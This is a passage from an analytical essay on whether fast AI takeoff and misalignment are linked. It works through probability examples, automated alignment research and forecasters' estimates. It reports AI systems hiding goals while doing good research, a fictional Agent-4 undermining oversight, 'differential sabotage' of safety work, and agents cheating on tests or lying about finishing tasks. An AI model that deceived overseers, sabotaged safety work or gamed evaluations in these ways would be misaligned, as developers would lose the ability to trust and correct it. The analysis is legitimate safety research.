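Inheritance makes a much bigger difference here than shorter checks do. But inheritance doesn't depend on speed, since a flaw could carry over just as well in a slow takeoff if AI systems did the research. It helps link fast takeoff to misalignment because automating research makes both inheritance and speed more likely.

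There is little evidence that flaws would carry over in this way. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, describes such a process in detail. Each generation of AI at a company is more capable and harder to supervise than the last, until one called Agent-4 works against its developers while appearing to obey them. It prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but as fiction it can't show how likely they are.

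Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence about how well current models would do the checking. They found the models worse than experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held up. In capabilities research, a lucky result tends to come to light when the improvement fails to appear in later models, but there may be no such follow-up when a model passes a safety test by luck.

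Safety research is also harder to score than the problems in TasteVal. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, where the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The company estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If experts disagree this often about which experiments are worth running, developers will find it hard to train or test a model's judgement of safety research. AI might therefore learn to speed up capabilities research, where scores are often clearer, before anyone can trust it to judge safety research.

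Severe enough misalignment could slow research down instead. Halstead thinks it plausible that models' poor reasoning habits and imperfect alignment will be what delays full coding automation. An AI researcher that misreports its results is of little use to a company trying to make fast progress. This weakens the link between fast takeoff and misalignment only when the misalignment interferes with the work. A system could still do excellent research while hiding misaligned goals.

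### Outsiders who see less and have less time

A successful response may have to come from outside the company, especially if its own staff no longer follow the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that companies might use their best systems to automate research instead of selling them widely. Progress could then accelerate a great deal before most of the world knew, because customers, journalists and regulators would still be judging AI by the products they could buy.

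Independent tests may not fill the gap. METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and compares the models with people doing the same tasks. Longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have almost stopped making these measurements by 2027. Outsiders might then be unable to tell steady progress from the start of a takeoff.

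Lifland's forecast gives a rough idea of how quickly people would have to respond. If they start on the day AI fully automates coding and take a year, there is a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives before they finish. If they take three years, the chance is 60%. If outsiders learn of the milestone six months late, even a six-month response has a 30% chance of finishing too late.

Misalignment makes it more likely that the response will start late, because a misaligned system has a reason to hide what it is doing. In *AI 2027*, a shrinking group of people manages a growing number of AI systems, and Agent-4 quietly weakens their oversight. The more of the company's work such a system does, the more of the evidence it handles. The chance of a failed response therefore has to be conditional on both earlier premises, because a company could survive a fast takeoff if its AI systems were honest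 and reported problems, or a slow one with dishonest systems if people had time to catch them.

Davidson and Eth recommend watching for early signs of acceleration and putting strong technical safeguards in place before AI automates research. This preparation would weaken the link between fast takeoff and misalignment, because safeguards that already exist don't need months to take effect.

### Estimates that vary the time available

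No forecaster in this debate seems to have published a chance of misalignment for a fast takeoff beside one for a slow takeoff. The nearest substitutes are estimates of how the risk changes when people have more time and try harder. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives the risk of AI takeover under five plans:

- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
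- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years.
- Plan C: a leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on misalignment.
- Plan D: a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

The risk of takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. A takeover happens only if the systems are misaligned and people fail to stop them, so these figures roughly combine premises B and C.

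Multiplying the chance of Plan E by the overall risk of takeover gives too low a joint probability. The correction factor is Plan E's 75% risk divided by the overall risk, which is the average risk across all five plans, weighted by how likely each plan is. If that average were 40%, the factor would be 1.9, and if it were 30%, the factor would be 2.5. For Plan A, an average of 40% gives a factor of about 0.2, because takeover is much less likely when people have ten years to prevent it.

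Kokotajlo's estimates show a similar gap. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo has put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if something like this happens. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. He argues that a few months is too little time to solve alignment, partly because a capable system could hide its flaws until it was too late to correct them.

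If "more likely than not" means at least 50%, the risk without the plan is at least 3.3 times the risk with it. The correction factor is nevertheless small. The scenario's creators give a plan of this kind a 5% to 20% chance. At 10%, and with the risk set to 50% if there is no such plan, the overall risk is

0.1 x 0.15 + 0.9 x 0.50 = 46.5%

The factor for "no plan and catastrophe" is 0.50 / 0.465, or 1.08. It couldn't exceed 1.11 whatever the two risks were, because "no plan" already has a 90% chance. Kokotajlo's overall estimate therefore already assumes that people will probably rush. The correction would be large for someone who thought a slow, careful approach was about as likely as a race and had estimated the overall risk without considering which would happen.

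The two have worked together, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi names both among the people behind the plan and praises their forecasting records. Greenblatt came second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. These records are a good reason to take their views on AI progress seriously, but nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of AI takeover.

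Both sets of estimates depend on political will and lead time as well as takeoff speed. Lead time is how long a developer can spend on safety before its rivals catch up. A company could have little lead time in a slow takeoff if rivals were close behind, or a lot in a fast takeoff if it were far ahead. Governments that could agree on a ten-year delay would probably also inspect AI companies more closely and punish reckless ones. Some of the gap between 7% and 75% would therefore remain even if takeoff were equally fast under every plan.

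Time matters to people who plan for these situations. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that a company with only a short lead should probably accept some risk of losing control at earlier stages, to save time for making the eventual handover to AI systems safe. But to isolate the effect of speed, a forecaster would have to keep the plan the same and change only the length of the takeoff, for example by estimating the risk under Plan C for a six-month takeoff and again for a three-year one.

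## The case that automated AI research weakens or reverses the link

The case for a strong link depends on four assumptions, all of which critics dispute: checks fall behind research, AI systems with bad goals can still speed research up, automation makes progress much faster, and people don't slow down in response. Some objections imply a lower chance of fast takeoff or misalignment, which matters for total risk but doesn't by itself weaken the link. Others imply that the link is weaker or negative, as in the earlier example where automation made misalignment less likely and the correction factor fell to 0.8.

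### AI that does the safety research

Automation threatens alignment mainly if AI speeds up capabilities research while people still do safety research by hand, but the same AI systems could do both kinds of research. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up work on capabilities. In the other, AI that people can already use safely helps them make the next generation safe, for example by running alignment experiments, improving computer security or forecasting risks. He wants the second loop to outpace the first or help people restrain it.

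Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely if safety work can't benefit from AI labour "in a comparable way", at least where alignment is fairly hard and nobody holds capabilities back for long. The sign of the link therefore depends on whether safety or capabilities work speeds up more.

The earlier example of flaws passing from model to model can show this. With nine-month steps and six-month checks, the risk after ten steps was 18%. If automation makes research three times as fast, a step takes three months and leaves two months for checks.

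| Speed-up of checks | Chance that a step leaves an undetected flaw | Risk after ten steps | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 45% | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2% | 18% | 1 |
| 6 times | 0.4% | 4% | 0.35 |

The factors assume that takeoff has an even chance of being fast, and is fast only if AI automates research. Checks have to speed up as much as research to remove the link. If they speed up more, the link turns negative and the marginal probability of misalignment falls, from 18% to 11% in the last case. If checks don't speed up at all, that probability rises to 32%.

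Many alignment research tasks should be easy to speed up. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that they resemble other machine-learning engineering, since researchers have to write and debug complex code, use computing power and find good training data.

Judging the results is harder. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of research by how their results can be judged. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In ordinary science, experiments and mathematics can settle most disputes. In conceptual research, people can only think about whether an argument is right. Capabilities research has many numbers to improve. Alignment research has some, and many ordinary experiments, but parts of it are conceptual, and people have a poor record of agreeing on conceptual questions.

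Even a small share of work that only people can do can limit how much AI speeds up a field. Suppose AI does most tasks ten times as fast as people, but 5% of capabilities research and 20% of alignment research consist of judgements that only people can make. Capabilities research then runs 6.9 times as fast as before, and alignment research only 3.6 times as fast.

Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. Developers could start with an AI that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts, without needing one that can solve the whole alignment problem at once. Such an AI should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. It could run huge numbers of experiments, including some on how to supervise AI that does conceptual work.

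He adds that capabilities research also suffers from poor evaluation. An AI that cheats on coding tasks or flatters its user's favourite theory wastes a company's time, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these problems. But a company can repeat a failed training run, whereas it may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed argument that a powerful system is safe. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue or chip production, while measuring alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

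### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The aim was to bring out as much of the student's ability as possible despite the teacher's mistakes. Two human researchers spent seven days on the most promising existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability. A team of Claude agents closed 97% after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains then disappeared in production.

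*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents' fixes for alignment failures would carry over to new conditions. Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception, power seeking and caving in to users' mistaken beliefs. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared their results. A separate program scored the trained models, partly on a test that the agents never saw.

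The best method for each failure improved the model's score on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

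The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the experiment shows that safety research can benefit greatly from AI labour when there is a good metric to optimise.

People had to supply those numbers. Agents that worked on a single test found methods that didn't generalise, so each failure needed several tests that measured it in different ways. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. For instance, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and others hid their use of forbidden test data. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught.

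### Safety evidence with shared mistakes

Automated safety research could also make people too confident. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of the AI systems is trying to deceive anyone.

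Researchers can't safely put a dangerous system in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. Training an AI to win human approval may teach it to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

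Combining the evidence is even harder, because automated researchers that share training data and weights may have the same blind spots. Suppose five tests each miss a misaligned system 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time. If half of each test's failures come from a blind spot that affects all five, they all miss it about 10% of the time, more than 300 times as often. A developer who assumed independence would release the system with far too much confidence in its safety.

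So AI labour could produce far more safety research without making misalignment much less likely. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety work but can't yet overpower humanity. But he also worries that developers might pass through it too quickly to benefit, or spend most of their AI labour on capabilities.

For now, the evidence supports a comparable speed-up only for failures that researchers already know how to measure. A forecaster who thinks these failures make up most of the alignment problem could reasonably expect a weak or negative link. One who thinks the main danger comes from goals that tests don't reveal should expect a positive link, though perhaps a weaker one than if AI couldn't help with safety at all.

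### Whether fast progress is evidence of alignment

AI systems that misreport their research results slow a company down, so very fast progress could be evidence that the company's AI systems are doing roughly what it wants.

Suppose misalignment has a 30% chance, and takeoff has a 35% chance of being fast if the systems are aligned but only 20% if they are misaligned. Then:

P(A) = 0.7 x 0.35 + 0.3 x 0.20 = 30.5%

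P(B given A) = 0.06 / 0.305 = 20%

Learning that takeoff is fast lowers the chance of misalignment from 30% to 20%. The link is negative, with a correction factor of about 0.66.

But a system could do excellent research while hiding its goals. Engineers can confirm that a new training method halves the number of chips needed even if they don't know why the AI proposed it.

Suppose, then, that half of misaligned systems misbehave openly in their work and the other half hide their goals. The chance of a fast takeoff is 5% with the first kind and 35% with the second, and 35% is also the chance with aligned systems. The average for misaligned systems is still 20%, so the factor for fast takeoff and misalignment doesn't change. However, seven in eight of the misaligned systems that drive a fast takeoff now hide their goals.

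That makes a failed response more likely. If people fail to stop open misbehaviour 30% of the time and hidden misalignment 80% of the time, they fail against 55% of misaligned systems on average, but 74% of those in a fast takeoff. All three premises hold 4.4% of the time, compared with 5.0% if takeoff speed were unrelated to either kind of misalignment. The selection argument makes the link between speed and misalignment negative, but it has much less effect on the probability of the full scenario, because it mostly removes systems that people were likely to stop anyway.

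Companies can also gain speed from models with obvious faults. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and another in which GPT-5.5 lied about finishing the task in 29% of cases. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, probably mainly because of AI. This evidence is only indirect, because cheating on tests isn't the same as seeking power.

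Deliberate sabotage could reverse the argument. Carlsmith uses the term "differential sabotage" for power-seeking AI that does good work on capabilities and poor work on safety. A company with such AI researchers would see fast progress on everything it could easily measure. Misalignment would then slow safety work without slowing takeoff, which would weaken or eliminate the selection effect.

### Automation without much acceleration

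Automating AI research might not make takeoff fast. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a new model, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI was already writing most of the company's production code, but according to the news site Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

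The 88% figure doesn't show how much human work remains, because a change that needs a minute of human attention counts as much as one that needs a day.

A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own.

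Both statements could be true. AI could be doing much of the work while progress continues at its old pace, if each improvement takes more effort than the last. The company also released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but these offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress in capabilities.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence of acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before.

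The estimate falls to 1.4 times if METR includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI's speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two, although its private central estimate was just below two.

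OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running a trained model). OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

Inventing new methods may be harder to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

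If automation speeds research up only modestly, fast takeoff is less likely and its link with misalignment is weaker. In the earlier example of a moderate driver, fast takeoff had a 50% chance under high automation and 10% under low. Lowering the 50% to 20% halves the marginal probability of fast takeoff, from 30% to 15%. The joint probability of fast takeoff and misalignment falls from 11% to 5%, and the correction factor falls from 1.2 to 1.1. The link can become negative this way only if automation slows progress down.

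However, today's modest speed-up may grow. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Even automation that saves little time could raise total risk, without changing the correction factor, if people understand their models less well as a result.

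### Slow organisations

Other critics doubt that rapid progress inside AI companies would quickly change the rest of the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow.

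Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives examples of slow adoption. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether someone would commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because people couldn't be sure newer ones were safe. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

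In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. More importantly, AI companies can use each new model for research straight away, because they know how to use AI and face little regulation.

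The AI Futures Project also disputes that there is a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn from the real world. Companies needed two decades to develop self-driving cars, partly because they couldn't safely gather experience any faster. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI might also learn much more from each hour of driving.

This reply is convincing about research inside AI companies, where slow hospitals don't delay takeoff, but less so about what happens afterwards, since an AI system might still need people, factories or institutions to gain power. If so, people would have more time to respond, and the chance of a failed response would be lower and depend less on takeoff speed.

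However, regulators and courts are also slow to respond, and may need years to deal with a system that a company built in months. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. That gap could limit how much research AI can automate, making fast takeoff less likely, but it would also favour capabilities research over alignment research.

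### Developers that slow down

People may also respond to rapid progress by slowing it. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

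The delay may have little effect on takeoff. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, around 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its decision doesn't bind its rivals.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. A fixed wait takes up more of the time between models when progress is fast. If a new model arrives every six months, 14 days is about 8% of the interval, but if one arrives every month, it is almost half. Older models can keep working during the wait, so research would slow by less than these percentages.

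Whether slowing down changes the link depends on why developers do it. If they respond only to speed, they are equally likely to slow down whether or not their systems are misaligned, so fast takeoff becomes less likely but its link with misalignment doesn't change. The Anthropic delay seems closer to this case, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

The link could become negative if people respond to signs of misalignment by preventing a fast takeoff. Suppose misalignment has a 30% chance, and takeoff has a 30% chance of being fast if nobody intervenes. Half of misaligned systems show clear warning signs in time, and people then prevent 60% of the fast takeoffs that would otherwise occur. The chance of fast takeoff is now 21% if the systems are misaligned and still 30% if they are aligned. The probability of misalignment given fast takeoff is therefore 23%, or 0.77 times the original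 30%. As with the selection argument, the misaligned systems that remain in fast takeoffs are disproportionately those that gave no warning.

Competition could instead strengthen the link, because the developers most willing to slow down are probably also the most careful. Suppose a careful and a careless company are equally likely to lead AI development. The chance of misalignment is 20% if the careful company leads and 40% if the careless one does. Takeoff has a 30% chance of being fast in either case, so speed and misalignment are independent, with a joint probability of 9%. If the careful company then halves its own chance of a fast takeoff, the joint probability falls to 7.5%, but the probability of misalignment given fast takeoff rises from 30% to 33%, and the correction factor rises from 1 to 1.1.

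## What forecasters' own numbers show about dependence

Forecasters have published many probabilities for the premises of an AI catastrophe. These can be combined by averaging each premise across people and multiplying the averages, or by multiplying each person's own numbers and averaging the products. The second method gives a higher answer if people who give a high number for one premise also tend to give high numbers for the others. In two sets of published numbers, its answer is almost twice that of the first method. But that ratio describes how people disagree, which may have little to do with how the premises depend on one another.

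### Mixing different people's answers

In 2022, the health economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 readers of AI-risk blogs and forums, 14 of whom called themselves experts, for his entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. He adapted Carlsmith's six premises to fit the contest question. He assumed that people would build the relevant AI systems, and he added a premise to exclude cases where someone deliberately tells an AI to wipe out humanity.

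He then created 5,000 imaginary forecasters by picking one respondent's answer at random for each premise. Each one might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could contain a misbehaving system. He multiplied each imaginary forecaster's answers together, and the average result was 9.6%.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that mixing different respondents' answers would make no difference if people's answers to different questions were unrelated, and suggested comparing the results with and without mixing. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the average rose to 17.3%, 1.8 times the average with mixing.

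Another commenter gave an extreme example of how this can happen. Aida gives each of six stages a 10% chance, and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's overall estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so their average is 47%. Averaging their answers at each stage instead gives 54.5% per stage, which makes the chance of all six only 2.6%.

Bates also reported geometric means, which are found by multiplying the numbers and taking a root. They were 1.6% with mixing and 2.3% without. Correlation between the answers can't explain this difference by itself. If everyone answers every question, mixing leaves the geometric mean of the products unchanged, because the same answers are multiplied together. For Aida and Bjorn, it is 0.1% with or without mixing.

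However, Bates averaged odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and they rise steeply as the probability nears 100%. The geometric mean of the odds for Aida and Bjorn corresponds to a probability of 0.1% with mixing and 0.4% without. Averaging odds may therefore explain part of Bates's gap. Some respondents also skipped questions, which could have affected both this gap and the factor of 1.8.

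Bates published a table of correlations between the answers to each pair of questions. The answers were more correlated than chance would explain, mostly in pairs that included the question of how hard alignment is. Positive correlations were more common than negative ones, which Bates accepted as some evidence that people differ in general optimism. He still considered it reasonable to treat the answers as independent.

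But weak links between pairs can add up. Six premises form 15 pairs. If each pair had a factor of 1.04 and these factors multiplied, the overall factor would be 1.8.

In his defence, Bates said he knew of no strong theoretical argument that any particular premises were closely linked. He also tried merging premises that might really be one, which left four, and many of the resulting estimates were still very low. But this check kept each person's answers together only within a merged premise, and still mixed different people's answers across the four.

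Bates also thought that an error of about 50% mattered little when people's estimates differed by factors of ten or more. That is reasonable for his main claim, that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, but less so for estimating the average risk.

The self-described experts and the other respondents answered most questions similarly but differed on whether people could correct a misbehaving AI. The experts gave this about a one-in-four chance and the others about even odds. That difference accounted for almost all of the gap between their overall estimates, so general optimism doesn't fully describe the disagreement either.

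### Ten sets of numbers for the same premises

Carlsmith's report allows a similar comparison. A public table lists the probabilities that twelve reviewers gave for his premises, and nine of them gave a number for all six. Of the other three, Soares answered the shorter version, one gave no number for the last premise, and one skipped the premise about alignment. Carlsmith's own numbers make a tenth complete row.

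| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment is hard | 4. Serious damage | 5. Humans lose power | 6. Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
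| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Mean | 62.2% | 68.5% | 51.0% | 58.3% | 52.0% | 84.9% | 10.6% |

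The mean of the ten products is 10.6%. Multiplying the mean of each premise gives about half as much:

0.622 x 0.685 x 0.510 x 0.583 x 0.520 x 0.849 = 5.6%

The ratio of the two is 1.9, close to the 1.8 in Bates's survey.

With only ten reviewers, the ratio depends on who is included. It falls to 1.7 without Kokotajlo, who gave the highest estimate, and to 1.6 without Thorstad, who gave the lowest. Removing both Kokotajlo and Lifland lowers it to 1.3. Keeping all ten reviewers but dropping the first premise, because advanced agents now look feasible, gives a ratio of 1.7.

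Reviewers' answers about how hard alignment is correlate especially strongly with their answers about whether humans lose power. The correlation is 0.91 across the ten rows and 0.87 without Thorstad. For this pair alone, multiplying each reviewer's two answers and then averaging the products gives a result 1.26 times as large as averaging the answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages. These premises roughly correspond to misalignment and a failed response. Answers on timelines and incentives have a slight negative correlation, because some of the reviewers who were most confident that advanced agents would be possible were less sure that people would have strong reasons to build them.

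The table has no column for takeoff speed, but speed may explain some of the disagreement. According to the summaries beside the numbers, Aschenbrenner, who gave premise 5 a 20% chance, thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless takeoff was extremely sudden or the systems kept up a coordinated deception for long. If reviewers assumed different speeds, that could have affected their answers on both alignment and human control.

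### When disagreement can stand in for dependence

Neither ratio measures how strongly one premise affects another. If ten forecasters all consider the premises independent, but some are gloomier than others about every one of them, their numbers will still give a ratio above 1.

The ratio can also be 1 when every forecaster believes in a strong link. Suppose ten forecasters all accept the earlier strong-driver example, which has a correction factor of 2.7, and condition each number correctly. Their numbers are identical, so averaging first or multiplying first gives the same answer, about 12%.

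Carlsmith also asked reviewers for conditional probabilities, as he had used himself, so multiplying his 5% by 1.9 could count the dependence twice.

However, the ratio does matter to a reader who can't tell which reviewer is right. For that reader, the premises depend on a shared factor, as they did on the level of automation in the earlier examples. Every premise is likely if Kokotajlo is right, but several are very unlikely if Thorstad is. The appropriate estimate for that reader is therefore the average of the products of each reviewer's probabilities, which is 10.6%.

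The chain rule gives the same answer if the reader reweights the reviewers as premises come true. When an early premise comes true, the reviewers who gave it a higher probability deserve more weight on the later ones. The table below starts with equal weights and shows the probability the reader should give each premise once the earlier ones have come true.

| Premise | Simple average | Average after updating on earlier premises |
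|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced agents are possible | 62% | 62% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 69% | 66% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 51% | 59% |
| 4. Serious damage | 58% | 66% |
| 5. Humans lose power | 52% | 71% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 85% | 94% |
| Product | 5.6% | 10.6% |

The average for premise 5 changes the most, rising from 52% to 71%. This is because Kokotajlo and Lifland's combined weight would rise from a fifth of the total to 54% if the first four premises came true, and they think humans would probably lose power in that situation.

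This calculation assumes that one reviewer is right about everything, but Aschenbrenner could be right about when advanced agents will arrive and Kokotajlo about alignment. If being right about one premise made a reviewer no more likely to be right about the others, the simple averages would be correct and the answer would be 5.6%. For most readers, the best answer is probably between 5.6% and the result of this calculation. The strong correlation between the answers on alignment and human control suggests that both reflect a deeper disagreement, so a reviewer who proves right about one deserves more trust on the other.

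The 10.6% average also uses equal weights, which are only a convenient starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland together account for about 70% of it, and giving each of them half as much weight as the others would lower the average to 7.7%. Carlsmith's reviewers aren't a random sample of experts, so a different group could have produced a different average.

### Direct estimates against multiplied ones

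Researchers can test whether splitting a question into stages lowers people's answers by comparing the product of each person's stage probabilities with their direct estimate of the whole scenario. The reviewers' table includes an overall probability for everyone. In nine of the ten complete rows, it is close to the product, perhaps because most reviewers calculated it by multiplying.

Kokotajlo is the exception, because his six numbers multiply to 43.5% but he put the overall chance at 65%, about 1.5 times as high. His summary mentions a concern about the multiple-stage fallacy. To reach 65% with the first premise kept at 77%, the other five would have to multiply to 84%, but his numbers for them multiply to 57%.

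One possible explanation is that he failed to allow for dependence. Another is that the 65% includes catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. Lifland, for example, gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario but about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

Bates's respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their answers roughly matched the products of their separate estimates. This suggests that multiplying didn't lower their estimates much. But they answered all the questions in one short survey, so some may have adjusted their numbers to make them agree.

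The company Good Judgment ran a larger exercise for Carlsmith with funding from Open Philanthropy. It recruited superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to review his report. They gave their estimates separately, then debated them on a shared platform and made final updates in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
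| 1. Advanced agents are possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Serious damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humans lose power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the numbers above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall probability is about five times the product of their medians. Because medians don't multiply the way individual probabilities do, this gap is weaker evidence than it seems that multiplying lowers estimates.

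Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two premises. The first gives 20% and 90%, the second 90% and 20%, and the third 20% for both. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the three people's own products are 18%, 18% and 4%. The median of their products is therefore 18%, which is 4.5 times the product of the medians, although everyone multiplied correctly. Some unknown part of the superforecasters' gap could have arisen in the same way.

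In its survey, Good Judgment explained the multiple-stage fallacy, including the failure to allow for correlations. It asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given the whole scenario and, if so, in which direction. These answers would avoid the problem with medians, but Carlsmith's summary of the project doesn't tally them.

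The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and more optimistic about the last three, so their numbers also don't fit a single scale from optimism to pessimism. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three, they multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They expected advanced agents that are hard to align, but doubted that these would do enormous damage or take power from people.

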